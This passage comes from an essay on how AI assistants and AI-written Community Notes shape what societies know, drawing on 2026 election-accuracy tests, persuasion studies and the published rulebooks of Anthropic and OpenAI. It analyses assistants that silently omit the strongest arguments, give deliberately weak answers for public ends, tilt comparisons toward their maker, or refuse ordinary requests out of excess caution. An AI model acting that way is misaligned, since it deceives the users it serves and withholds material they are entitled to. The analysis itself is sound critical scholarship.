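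Since July 2025, X has let users submit notes written by AI. In the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes. DiResta (2026) reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that by October X itself was running the six AI writers that dominated the programme.

X's defence is that AI may write notes but only people may rate them. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) makes this case and presents AI notes as an addition to human work. Keith Coleman, one of the paper's authors, is a vice-president of product at X. The results may well be better for readers. The R Street Institute's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X’s Community Notes Platform* summarises an analysis of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and concludes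 that AI writers outperform human ones.

Kitsik's case for participation does not depend on ordinary people doing the work best. If X's own software writes most of the notes, raters can still reject them, but they have less influence over which posts get a note and what it says. They also get less practice in finding sources and explaining mistakes. Their power was already limited, because X sets the scoring formula and decides the order of the feed. Being able to write notes does not help a user who objects to how the platform ranks posts.

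### Germany's Forum against Fakes

A citizens' assembly can discuss those larger questions. In 2024, Germany's Forum against Fakes brought together more than 120 randomly selected people to discuss disinformation, while over 423,000 others took part online. The process produced 15 recommendations and 28 detailed measures, according to Innovation in Politics' *Forum against Fakes*. Jain (2025), who works for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation involved in the project, describes debates in which participants continually had to take freedom of expression into account.

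Random selection avoids the problem of the busy minority, since people cannot join just because they feel strongly or have time to spare. But the assembly could not make changes itself. It gave its report to the interior minister in September 2024, leaving the government and the platforms to decide whether to act. A Community Notes rater has a tiny but direct effect on what other users see. Each assembly member had a larger share of the group's influence, but it was much less certain that the group would have any effect.

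The online votes also suggest that some participants may have been more willing to regulate other people than themselves, like the users in Grill's argument who want a filter for everybody else's sake. The Bertelsmann Stiftung reports that 73 per cent approved of labelling content made by AI, but only 48 per cent approved of giving users a cooling-off period before they publish apparent disinformation. Support was generally lower for measures that directly affected people's own behaviour online. Any scheme of this kind could face the same difficulty, so a platform that asked a panel to choose its rules would do well to ask the members whether they would accept each rule for their own posts.

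## Do AI assistants change what a whole society reads and believes?

Everyone who opens a post on X can see the note attached to it, but an answer from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini goes only to the person who asked. Two neighbours who each ask whether garlic can replace blood pressure tablets may get differently worded answers.

AI assistants answer people privately, but their answers could still have public effects. If many people rely on a few assistants, one mistake can reach all of those people, and a slight push can move many opinions in the same direction. People who get answers privately may also stop reading and writing the public pages that others depend on.

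Most researchers have studied this by asking AI assistants questions and grading the answers. That shows what people would read if they asked, but not how many people ask or what they believe afterwards. Experiments with volunteers can measure changes in individual beliefs, but evidence about whole populations is much rarer.

### How many people ask

Estimates of how many Americans turned to AI before the November 2026 midterm elections differ by a factor of five. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273. The polling firm Change Research questioned 1,892 people for *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan,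 2026) cites a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship.

| Pollster | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National Conference on Citizenship | Had used AI to look up election information | About 40 per cent |
| AP-NORC, September | Had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21 per cent |
| Change Research, May | Were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15 per cent |
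| Pew, October | Were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8 per cent |

The wording probably explains much of the difference. AP-NORC included people who planned to use AI but had not yet done so. People asked about "AI" may also have counted the summaries that search engines now put above their results, which people asked about chatbots might not have counted. By most of these figures, chatbots were a minor source. In the Change Research survey, 68 per cent of respondents expected to use news articles and 62 per cent to talk to friends, family or colleagues.

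*Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 10 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5 per cent were about elections or voting. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that political questions made up between 5 and 18 per cent of queries in collections of Grok and ChatGPT conversations. In both sets of records, most people wanted facts, such as a candidate's position. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing how to vote on judicial races and ballot measures. Voters usually know least about these contests, so an assistant may have the most influence there.

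The use of AI chatbots for news is growing quickly, though from a low base. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, puts weekly use at 10 per cent worldwide, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent of people call AI their main source of news. Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in Britain or the United States.

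Health is a bigger subject. In a June poll by KFF (2026), a health research organisation, 29 per cent of US adults said they consulted chatbots about health at least monthly, almost as many as the 31 per cent who used social media. In March, KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32 per cent had asked chatbots about health in the past year. If the two polls are comparable, most people who ask chatbots about health do so at least monthly. Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly all of them find the answers helpful, although patients can also find wrong answers helpful.

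All these surveys miss some people who read AI answers without asking for them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that Google put an AI summary above its results for 27 of 30 test questions, and Google doesn't let users turn the summaries off.

A small number of companies supply the most popular AI assistants. The six chatbots that NPR lists as the most commonly used in the United States come from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceXAI and Anthropic. American television news was also concentrated when three networks supplied most of it, but anyone could watch what they broadcast and complain about it. Outsiders have to guess what an assistant is telling other people, or test it.

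### When many people get the same mistake

A nonprofit ran the largest test before the midterms, and NPR reported it the day before the election in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) describe the design in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven AI services, including two of Google's search features. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

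In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote gave at least one wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9 per cent of answers, the errors were more serious and could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

When researchers asked the same voting questions in Spanish and English, 32 per cent of the Spanish questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the English ones.

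Some of the companies objected, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises their replies to NPR. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the work through an API, a connection meant for software developers. The nonprofit said it had compared the API answers with answers from the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

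OpenAI's complaint seems to concern a separate test in which NPR's reporters posed as three New York voters. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. When the reporters asked again, saying they were in a hurry, four gave lists to the liberal and conservative voters, but none gave one to the independent. OpenAI called this an attempt to elicit a particular response and said most voters don't use ChatGPT that way. Anthropic said that in one week of September, users asked whom or what to vote for in about one in 10,000 US Claude conversations. That is a fair point about how common the problem was in September, but it is weak evidence about the week of the election.

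Other tests produced different error rates. Bode and Groome report that Kevin Greene of Princeton found most answers about when, where and how to vote, and about who was eligible, were accurate 92 to 95 per cent of the time. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a test in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. These figures measure different things, since an incomplete answer may contain no error. Schaul and Duncan set a harder task, asking six chatbots for complete voter guides for addresses in every US county. One ChatGPT guide for Missouri included a Senate race that did not exist.

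The nonprofit's results also suggest that assistants do not all make the same mistakes. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The main risk is that people who use the same assistant will come to share its errors.

Suppose 10,000 people in each of 100 counties want to know when to register to vote. If each asks a neighbour, and 14 per cent of neighbours are wrong, 1,400 people in every county get a bad answer. Suppose instead that they all ask one assistant, which gives everybody in a county the same date and is wrong about 14 counties. All 10,000 people in each of those 14 counties are misled, and nobody elsewhere is. Either way, 140,000 people get a bad answer. But the assistant's mistakes are more likely to decide a local election, and a voter who checks with a friend may only hear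 the same answer from the same assistant. The company can correct a date for everyone at once, though, which nobody can do with 10,000 neighbours. Real assistants vary their answers, so their effect lies somewhere between these two cases.

Different assistants can still share an error if they use the same source. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been inventing data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found the firm's figures in AI answers about 15 races. *The New York Times* and several other poll aggregators had also used the figures, so the assistants passed on a deception that had already fooled professionals. This looks much like the problem with fake journals.

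These tests graded answers, so they don't show whether anyone missed a deadline. They also didn't compare the chatbots with what voters would otherwise have read. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, made that comparison. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, wrote two questions about each, and put the questions to the six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots correctly rejected the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the search engines. NPR was fairly generous to the search engines, since a first page of results failed only if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood.

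AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both. Their performance varied, though, and Google's summaries rejected most of the false stories. Google disputed the method and said the questions were rare. The test had only thirty questions, but that is enough to show that an error rate means little by itself. People may be better informed if they replace a search engine with a chatbot, but worse informed if they read only the summary.

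### Whether the answers are all alike

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models, the systems behind AI assistants, tend to give similar responses even to open-ended requests with no correct answer. It presented this as a long-term threat to human creativity. In its best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time produced responses that fell into two groups.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example with several methods and did not find two groups. They also criticised the general claim for relying on a comparison between responses to one prompt and responses to unrelated prompts. Two people writing about time will sound more alike than one writing about time and one writing about soup. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sameness comes from answering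 the same question, though some remains after they allow for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the instructions reliably makes the responses more varied.

Neither paper measured effects on readers, so neither shows that people who use these models come to write or think alike. In many cases, it would also be good for everyone to get the same answer. Everyone in a county should hear the same registration deadline, and if answers about garlic and blood pressure conflicted, some of them would be wrong.

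It matters more for questions on which reasonable people disagree. Digital Trends describes an analysis in which Grok gave more right-leaning responses than the other chatbots tested but still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Even Arya, a chatbot that the social network Gab markets on Christian and conservative values, frequently gave left-leaning answers. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI say they aim for neutrality. These findings, too, are evidence only about outputs, and they depend on which arguments the testers counted as left-leaning.

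### Changing people's minds

There is much better evidence that conversations with AI can change individual opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants. They used 19 language models, some specially trained to persuade, on 707 political issues, and then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

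Special training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. These increases are relative, so if an ordinary conversation moved people by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51 per cent improvement would bring that to about 12. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less. The persuasive models worked by quickly producing a lot of relevant information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

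Earlier AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average and could not match professional debaters. A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that AI was more persuasive, at least in written conversation.

We cannot work out how far a whole country's opinion will move from the effect on individuals alone. Labow reports that 10 per cent of US adults had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. Suppose they made up 10 per cent of voters, and their conversations moved 5 in every 100 of them from one party to the other. Half a per cent of all voters would then switch, changing the gap between the parties by one percentage point. If three of those five moved one way and two the other, the gap would change by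 only 0.2 points. Either change could decide a very close race, but most races are not that close. These switching rates are invented, and we cannot get real ones from the experiments, because their participants talked to models that were trying to persuade them, whereas most voters who consult an assistant want to know where a candidate stands.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and give their reasons. A model then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Confidence in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. By comparison, the German media-literacy training had no measurable advantage after two weeks. But the conspiracy study measured effects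 on individuals who agreed to take part, and many people who believe a conspiracy theory may never ask an assistant to argue with them.

Some people ask chatbots for this kind of check. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 33 per cent of those who use chatbots for news had asked one to assess a source's reliability. Since about 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news each week, that is roughly 3 per cent of the public. It was one of the more common uses in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low.

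### What happens to the public record

Programmers used to post their problems on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, where the replies stayed available to anyone with the same problem. A programmer who asks an AI assistant instead may get a faster answer, but nobody else can find it later. The public answer was a public good in the economic sense, and someone who now asks privately has little reason to consider what other people lose without it.

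The strongest evidence of an effect on a population comes from online Q&A sites. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Relative to these sites, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release. The quality of posts did not change significantly, and experienced users and newcomers cut back similarly, so the site did not lose only its easy questions. However, programmers took up AI unusually early, and a site about gardening or local history might not have lost as much activity.

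The evidence on Wikipedia is weaker. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that visits by people had fallen roughly 8 per cent in a year. It blamed AI answers in search results and the growing popularity of social video, but a year-on-year comparison cannot separate their effects.

News publishers worry about the same thing. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4 per cent of all respondents in 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from an AI chatbot to the original story, compared with 19 per cent from search engines and 17 per cent from social media. But only 9 per cent of these respondents used chatbots for news at all, so the 4 per cent amounts to almost half of those users, if they remember their habits correctly. They were also more likely than other readers to say they clicked to verify something. Checking is sensible, since researchers at Washington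 University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries, as NPR reports.

AI also adds to what is online. Schaul and Duncan traced many of the mistakes in their voter guides to inaccurate websites that appeared to have been produced with AI's help. This could make errors harder to detect, because a claim that appears on five such websites may have only one source. Their test was not designed to measure how often this happens across the web.

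Campaigns are trying to influence chatbots' answers by writing material for them to repeat, according to Bot Mutiny, and NPR reports that propagandists use AI to produce more articles. Governments that control the press may have an advantage. Researchers publishing in *Nature* asked models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and English, and got more favourable answers in Chinese. They found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

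Good sources influence what assistants say too. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when unreliable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and others also found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. A local newspaper that publishes a careful correction may therefore inform many people who never read it. Local and regional news outlets supplied 17 per cent of the citations in the nonprofit's election test, more than the national press did. If readers stop visiting those outlets because assistants already report their findings, the assistants could lose one of their better sources.

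## Does answering one user count as designing an environment?

A company that trains an AI assistant affects what a great many people read, but each of them reads it as the answer to a question they asked. Whether the company is designing an environment or advising a person depends on what we are assessing. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether garlic can replace blood pressure tablets. There are three things to judge:

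- The reply is the answer this person reads.
- The reply policy is the general way the model answers everyone who sends that kind of message.
- The model's position is how heavily people depend on it and how easily they could use something else.

This division is an original suggestion, but the three can vary independently. An assistant that told everyone with a headache not to worry would give most of them a good reply, since most headaches are harmless, but its policy would still be terrible. A model can also gain a powerful position without its replies changing, for instance when a government signs a contract to put it in every school.

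### One reply to one person

If a person's epistemic environment is everything outside them that affects what they come to know, a reply to a user is plainly part of that user's environment, but so is a friend's remark over breakfast. If the friend's remark counted as environmental design, the term would no longer distinguish filtering a reservoir from talking to somebody, and the environmental defence was attractive because of the comparison with the reservoir.

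The user has also asked this assistant a question and will rely on the answer. If someone asks for the best arguments on one side and the assistant lists four, it is in effect claiming that these are the best, whereas a page's place in a ranking shows a reader only where the platform put it. If the company has trained the model to leave out a better argument, the assistant's claim is false. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that someone has a right to, among the clear cases of interference, and this omission is much closer to them than the demotion of the garlic page was.

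A public purpose doesn't justify the omission. The company may have reasoned that, over millions of conversations, including the argument would lead some people to refuse treatment. That might satisfy a health minister who asked about the policy, but it doesn't justify giving the user a worse answer than they wanted, particularly if they are a nurse preparing a talk and have no treatment to refuse.

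This objection from direct address is easy to overstate, because advisers do act on public reasons. A doctor may decline to prescribe antibiotics for a mild ear infection partly for other people's sake, since overuse breeds resistant bacteria. The doctor can tell the patient this reason, and the patient goes home knowing that they have no antibiotics. If the doctor instead handed over sugar pills in an antibiotics box, the public would benefit just as much, but the doctor would have deceived the patient. So the objection allows public reasons in a private conversation but requires the adviser to be open about them.

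If a model's answer leaves something out, the user can complain to the company that invited the question and trained the model. Someone might object that a machine doesn't address anybody. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that only something capable of deserving trust can fail to deserve it, and that language models are not capable of it because they have no internal means of checking or maintaining beliefs. If so, the user has no relationship with the model that an omission could betray, but can still complain to the company.

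The same paper also gives a reason to take the complaint seriously: a finished answer with no visible sign of uncertainty or conflicting evidence puts the reader in a position of "epistemic passivity", while a reader of search results can at least see that there are other results. The description of passivity fits some answers but not all, since an assistant can cite its sources and state what remains in dispute.

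### One policy for everybody

A reply policy looks much more like the things environmentalists study. The company sets it in advance for people it will never meet, and can change the answers they all receive at once. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a good model of the individual conversation is not enough to guide collective behaviour. It proposes laws requiring language models to follow norms of good discussion, organisational rules against harmful uses, and norms built into the models themselves.

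Some harms also exist only at the level of the policy. Suppose an adviser is wrong on 5 per cent of questions, and three people have the same question. They can each ask a different adviser, whose mistakes are independent of the others', or all receive the same model's answer. The table shows how often each outcome occurs.

| | Three independent advisers | The same answer from one model |
|---|---|---|
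| All three people are right | 85.7 per cent of questions | 95 per cent |
| Some are right and some are wrong | 14.3 per cent | Never |
| All three are wrong | About once in 8,000 questions | Once in 20 |

The figure in the last row is 0.05 cubed, which is 0.000125, or one in 8,000. As with the registration deadlines, the average number of people misled is the same either way, and all three are right more often with the shared answer. But when an independent adviser makes a mistake, the three can nearly always discover it by comparing notes, because at least one of them has a different answer. If the shared model is wrong, comparing notes doesn't reveal the mistake, because all three have the same answer.

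Agreement is therefore weaker evidence when people rely on the same model. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each adviser is right 95 per cent of the time. Two independent advisers will both be right 90.25 per cent of the time and both be wrong 0.25 per cent of the time, so if they agree, the chance that their answer is wrong drops from 5 per cent to less than 0.3 per cent. It stays at 5 per cent if the second adviser is a friend repeating the same model's answer.

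These figures are idealised, because human advisers don't make their mistakes independently and a model doesn't give everybody the same answer. Doctors who learned from the same textbooks in 1960 would have agreed that acid caused stomach ulcers. Suppose a shared mistake like this affects 2 per cent of questions, and each adviser's own mistakes bring their total to 5 per cent. All three will then be wrong about once in 50 questions, which is 160 times as often as if their mistakes were independent. A model's answers also vary with the wording of the question, what the user said earlier and chance. The difference between asking three people and asking one model is therefore much smaller than the table suggests, and it could disappear for a question on which all the experts had made the same mistake.

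Still, shared error is a good reason to call a reply policy environmental. Giving three people the same reply doesn't make any of the replies worse, but it leaves the group without anyone who has a different answer. No one could detect that loss by reading a single conversation.

### When the number of users matters

The number of people asking often doesn't change whether an answer is justified. Suppose 10,000 people ask for the case for a risky remedy, and one in 1,000 of them will be harmed by believing it. A policy of answering will harm ten people, which sounds much worse than a small risk to one anonymous user, but it will also give 9,990 people what they asked for. If answering one anonymous user was worth the risk, answering 10,000 is too, because the benefits and harms grow in the same proportion.

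The number of users matters when total harm grows faster than the number of people affected. Measles spreads much more easily once vaccination falls below roughly 95 per cent, so persuading a few more parents to refuse can do far more damage in a town near that level than in one well above it. Shared error works similarly, because a group loses more when its last dissenter adopts the common answer than when one of fifty dissenters does. Companies that cite their millions of users should be able to say whether they mean this kind of harm or the kind that simply adds up. This argument, too, is original and has no published source.

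One could also doubt that having a reply policy is special. A village doctor who tells every patient with back pain to keep moving has one, and we don't describe the doctor as designing the village's environment. The difference is partly one of degree. But the doctor can see that one patient is limping and another is frightened, while a policy for answering typed questions has to serve everyone who types the same words. A nurse preparing a talk may therefore get a warning meant for a patient, even if the policy is a good general rule.

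Users encounter the policy only through replies. A company can reasonably use environmental reasons to choose among honest replies, for example when deciding whether to put a warning first or last. But those reasons don't make a misleading reply acceptable, because the person reading it still asked a question.

### A model that people cannot avoid

In 2023, Buzzell briefly considered what would follow if AI became so centralised that people could not practically avoid relying on one language model. He suggested that the human judgements about safety, accuracy and toxic language built into its training might well amount to a strong substitution of judgement. Some of these judgements would be meant to benefit the user, and the company would then need an especially good justification for the limits it placed on people. He added that it might not have one, because a single model for everybody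 could well produce epistemic outliers, who would have done better without it.

As with search engines, he worries more about people having nobody else to turn to than about their letting others judge for them. He offers two remedies. One is to make the model's constraints transparent and involve the public in managing them, so that people are not subject to constraints they disagree with. The other is to remove whatever has made the model unavoidable.

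The remedies help different people. Transparency lets everyone see what the company has built in, but a user who dislikes it and has no other assistant to use still can't avoid it. Public involvement may change the rules, but some people will lose, as in any vote. Alternatives help those who lose, provided the assistants differ in the relevant way. If they all leave out the same argument, for example, users can't get it by switching.

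People can choose among several assistants, whose error rates differed considerably in the election tests, but a user who doesn't suspect errors has no reason to switch. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI as an extension of the mind, suggests why users might not suspect any. A search engine gave people sources to compare, whereas an assistant searches, evaluates and summarises in one step. People may then keep an "illusion of understanding", because they always have an explanation in front of them, while losing the "ability to audit" it. The paper calls this shift "epistemic centralization". The worry is plausible, although it slightly overstates how much people compared sources before, since many never looked beyond the first few results.

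A model's position is the easiest of the three to describe as part of an environment. It affects people who have never compared assistants, and we can assess it without blaming anyone, just as Amico-Korby and colleagues can call a house bad without blaming the architect. The word "design" fits less well, because a company may have become dominant simply by selling a better product.

The people who make a model hard to avoid often don't work for the company that trained it. A school may license one assistant for all its pupils, or a phone manufacturer may install one that is awkward to replace. These are ordinary decisions about a shared environment, and the people who make them can't claim merely to have answered a question. They could do much to address Buzzell's worry by offering a second assistant with a different reply policy.

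A chatbot's position can also change how we should judge a policy. People who choose Gab's chatbot Arya know roughly what slant they are getting. If a school gave every pupil a chatbot with an undisclosed slant, parents would have a serious complaint, even if its replies were identical to Arya's. A dominant position makes a silent omission worse, because the user is less likely to come across the missing material elsewhere, but it gives the company no extra permission to mislead an individual user.

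### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both documents deal with individual replies as well as general policies.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is written mainly for the model itself. Because the model usually can't verify who is writing to it, the document suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. It also notes that copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound, which is the problem of shared error described above.

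Under the constitution, the model should respect a user's right to make decisions about things "within their own life and purview". This purview is close to Shiffrin's idea of a person's sphere, and its boundaries are just as hard to define. The model should also give weight to users' long-term wellbeing, but "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, partly because it believes that training a model to do one narrow thing often has broad effects on its behaviour. Askell and colleagues give the example of training a model to always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics. The model might learn to protect itself instead of helping the person it is talking to. If they are right, a company that trains a model to be evasive about one dangerous remedy could make it evasive about many other subjects, and couldn't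 easily confine a reply policy to the cases that justified it.

The constitution also expresses a wider hope that Anthropic's models will play a good part in how a society comes to know things. The legal scholar Yuval Shany thinks it avoids some hard questions here. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports that he asks how the model's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers who are critical of the company, or to users comparing it with competitors. If the model left a rival product's main advantage out of such a comparison, no public purpose could explain the omission, but the user would be unable to tell it from one made for the public's sake.

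### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published by OpenAI, presents the new version as guidance organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

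The passage closest to the dispute over paternalism appears in Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. It warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, or what society ought to choose in future, because that would be "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". This sounds much like Shiffrin, and it covers public motives as well as concern for the user. In the Spec's example, someone is about to send an angry email. The model may point out that they could regret it, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

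In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had already said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own initiative. If a model withheld an argument from a user for the public's benefit, it would seem to break both rules.

The Spec also asks the model to approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America notes that the model should not assume they want one because they might enjoy hearing it. An earlier version included a rule that was explicitly about policies. As quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won't censor viewpoints*, it told the model not to avoid a subject when doing so, "if repeated at scale", could drive some opinions out of public debate. In this rule, concern for the shared environment is a reason to answer the individual, whereas most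 environmental arguments are about removing something.

Anthropic leaves more of the weighing of public considerations to the model's judgement in each case, while OpenAI relies more on stated principles and rules. Rules are easier for outsiders to examine, and Askell and colleagues accept that relying on judgement makes a model somewhat less predictable and transparent. But rules can't cover every question, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have such obvious answers that they don't show what to do in difficult cases.

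Neither document describes what users actually get. In OpenAI's own tests of earlier models, compliance with the Spec ranged from 72 per cent for GPT-4o to 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87 per cent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October version. Anthropic makes a similar admission about its constitution.

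Publishing such documents partly provides the transparency that Buzzell recommends. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) promises that people will be able to see the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, and Mowshowitz reports that the red-line principles have not changed. Constantin says OpenAI is also asking the public where it disagrees with the new version. But the public is only consulted, as in Germany's citizens' assembly, and OpenAI still makes the decision. A published rulebook is also of limited use to someone reading a particular answer, because they have no reason to look up a rule unless they already suspect that something is missing.

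### A request for the case against bacteria

Suppose a user asks for the strongest arguments that stomach ulcers come from acid and stress, not from bacteria. Doctors have abandoned that theory as a general account of ulcers, but it has real arguments in its favor. Drugs that reduce acid heal many ulcers. Most people who carry *Helicobacter pylori* never develop an ulcer. Some people get ulcers without carrying the bacterium, often because they take painkillers such as aspirin or ibuprofen. The main reason to reject the theory is that ulcers caused by the bacterium often came back after treatment that only reduced acid, whereas killing the bacterium usually cures them permanently. A user convinced by the old theory might refuse antibiotics they need.

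The company could train its model to handle such requests in at least three ways. The model could give these arguments at full strength and explain why doctors reject the conclusion. It could give them without that explanation. Or it could leave them out without saying so, and present as the strongest arguments only that ulcers feel worse in a stressful week and that many doctors once blamed stress.

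Three questions help to separate these replies. They are a suggestion, not an established test:

- Would the reason for replying this way survive if this were the only user?
- Could the company tell the user the reason?
- Could the user get any missing material elsewhere?

| | With context | Without context | Best arguments silently omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one user? | Yes, since a single reader also benefits from knowing why doctors disagree | Yes, since the user asked for only one side | Only if the reason is this user's own health, or harm they might do to others |
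| Could the company say so? | Yes, and the reply itself nearly does | Yes | No, since that would reveal that better arguments exist |
| Available elsewhere? | Nothing important is missing | Yes, and the user knows there is another side | Perhaps, but the user has no reason to look |

A defender of the silent omission has trouble answering the first question. If the reason for the omission is that this user might refuse antibiotics, it applies to a single user, but then the company is deciding what an adult may consider about their own stomach. That is paternalism on Shiffrin's definition, and very probably on Dworkin's. If the reason is the effect on public opinion, the omission may not be paternalistic on Dworkin's definition, but the reason has nothing to do with the person who asked, who gets a false answer so that other people's beliefs will be accurate.

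The omission may not even protect the user. Someone who takes ibuprofen every day could gain more from the argument about painkillers than from anything else in the reply, which makes this a case of what Joshi calls an epistemic spillover. A user who later finds the better arguments may also reasonably wonder what else the assistant left out.

Choosing between the other two replies is harder. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) discusses a similar conflict, in which someone sincerely wants to explore the theory that the earth is flat. It observes that users may find extra context unhelpful, irrelevant or pedantic, and leaves open how much of this "friction" is best for people. For the ulcer question, two sentences of context would probably be enough. They would take nothing away from the user, and someone who has just been prescribed antibiotics could badly need that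 context.

If the user has explained that they are writing a history of medicine and already know why the acid theory of ulcers failed, the model can leave that context out. Keeling's worry about telling people only one of two relevant facts doesn't apply, because this user asked for one side and knows the answer is one-sided. It would apply if a user asked what causes ulcers and got only the case for acid.

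A company that thinks the arguments are too dangerous can instead decline openly to provide them. The user would then know that something was missing, like a patient who leaves without antibiotics, and could look for it in a library. Declining would be far too cautious for ulcers. It is easier to defend when the danger is to other people, as with a request for a persuasive leaflet against the measles vaccine. One leaflet can reach many parents, so the reason for declining applies even with a single user, and the company can state it without embarrassment. But the company would still have no good reason to supply a deliberately weak leaflet and call it the best available.

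The questions have limits. A reason that a company can openly give users, such as that it favours its business partners' products, may still be a bad one. The answer to the third question also depends on the model's position. A historian with a university library can easily find the missing arguments, but a patient whose hospital provides a single assistant may not be able to.

It can also be hard to say what counts as an omission, since every reply leaves out nearly everything. A model that drops a weak argument to save space helps the user. It matters whether the company's training led the model to drop an argument because it was weak or because it might persuade people. No one can tell which from one reply, but testers might be able to from many. They could ask the model for the strongest arguments on both sides of a hundred old medical disputes and have historians of medicine judge what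 was missing. If the replies regularly left out the best arguments for the losing side but not for the winning side, the company would need to explain why.
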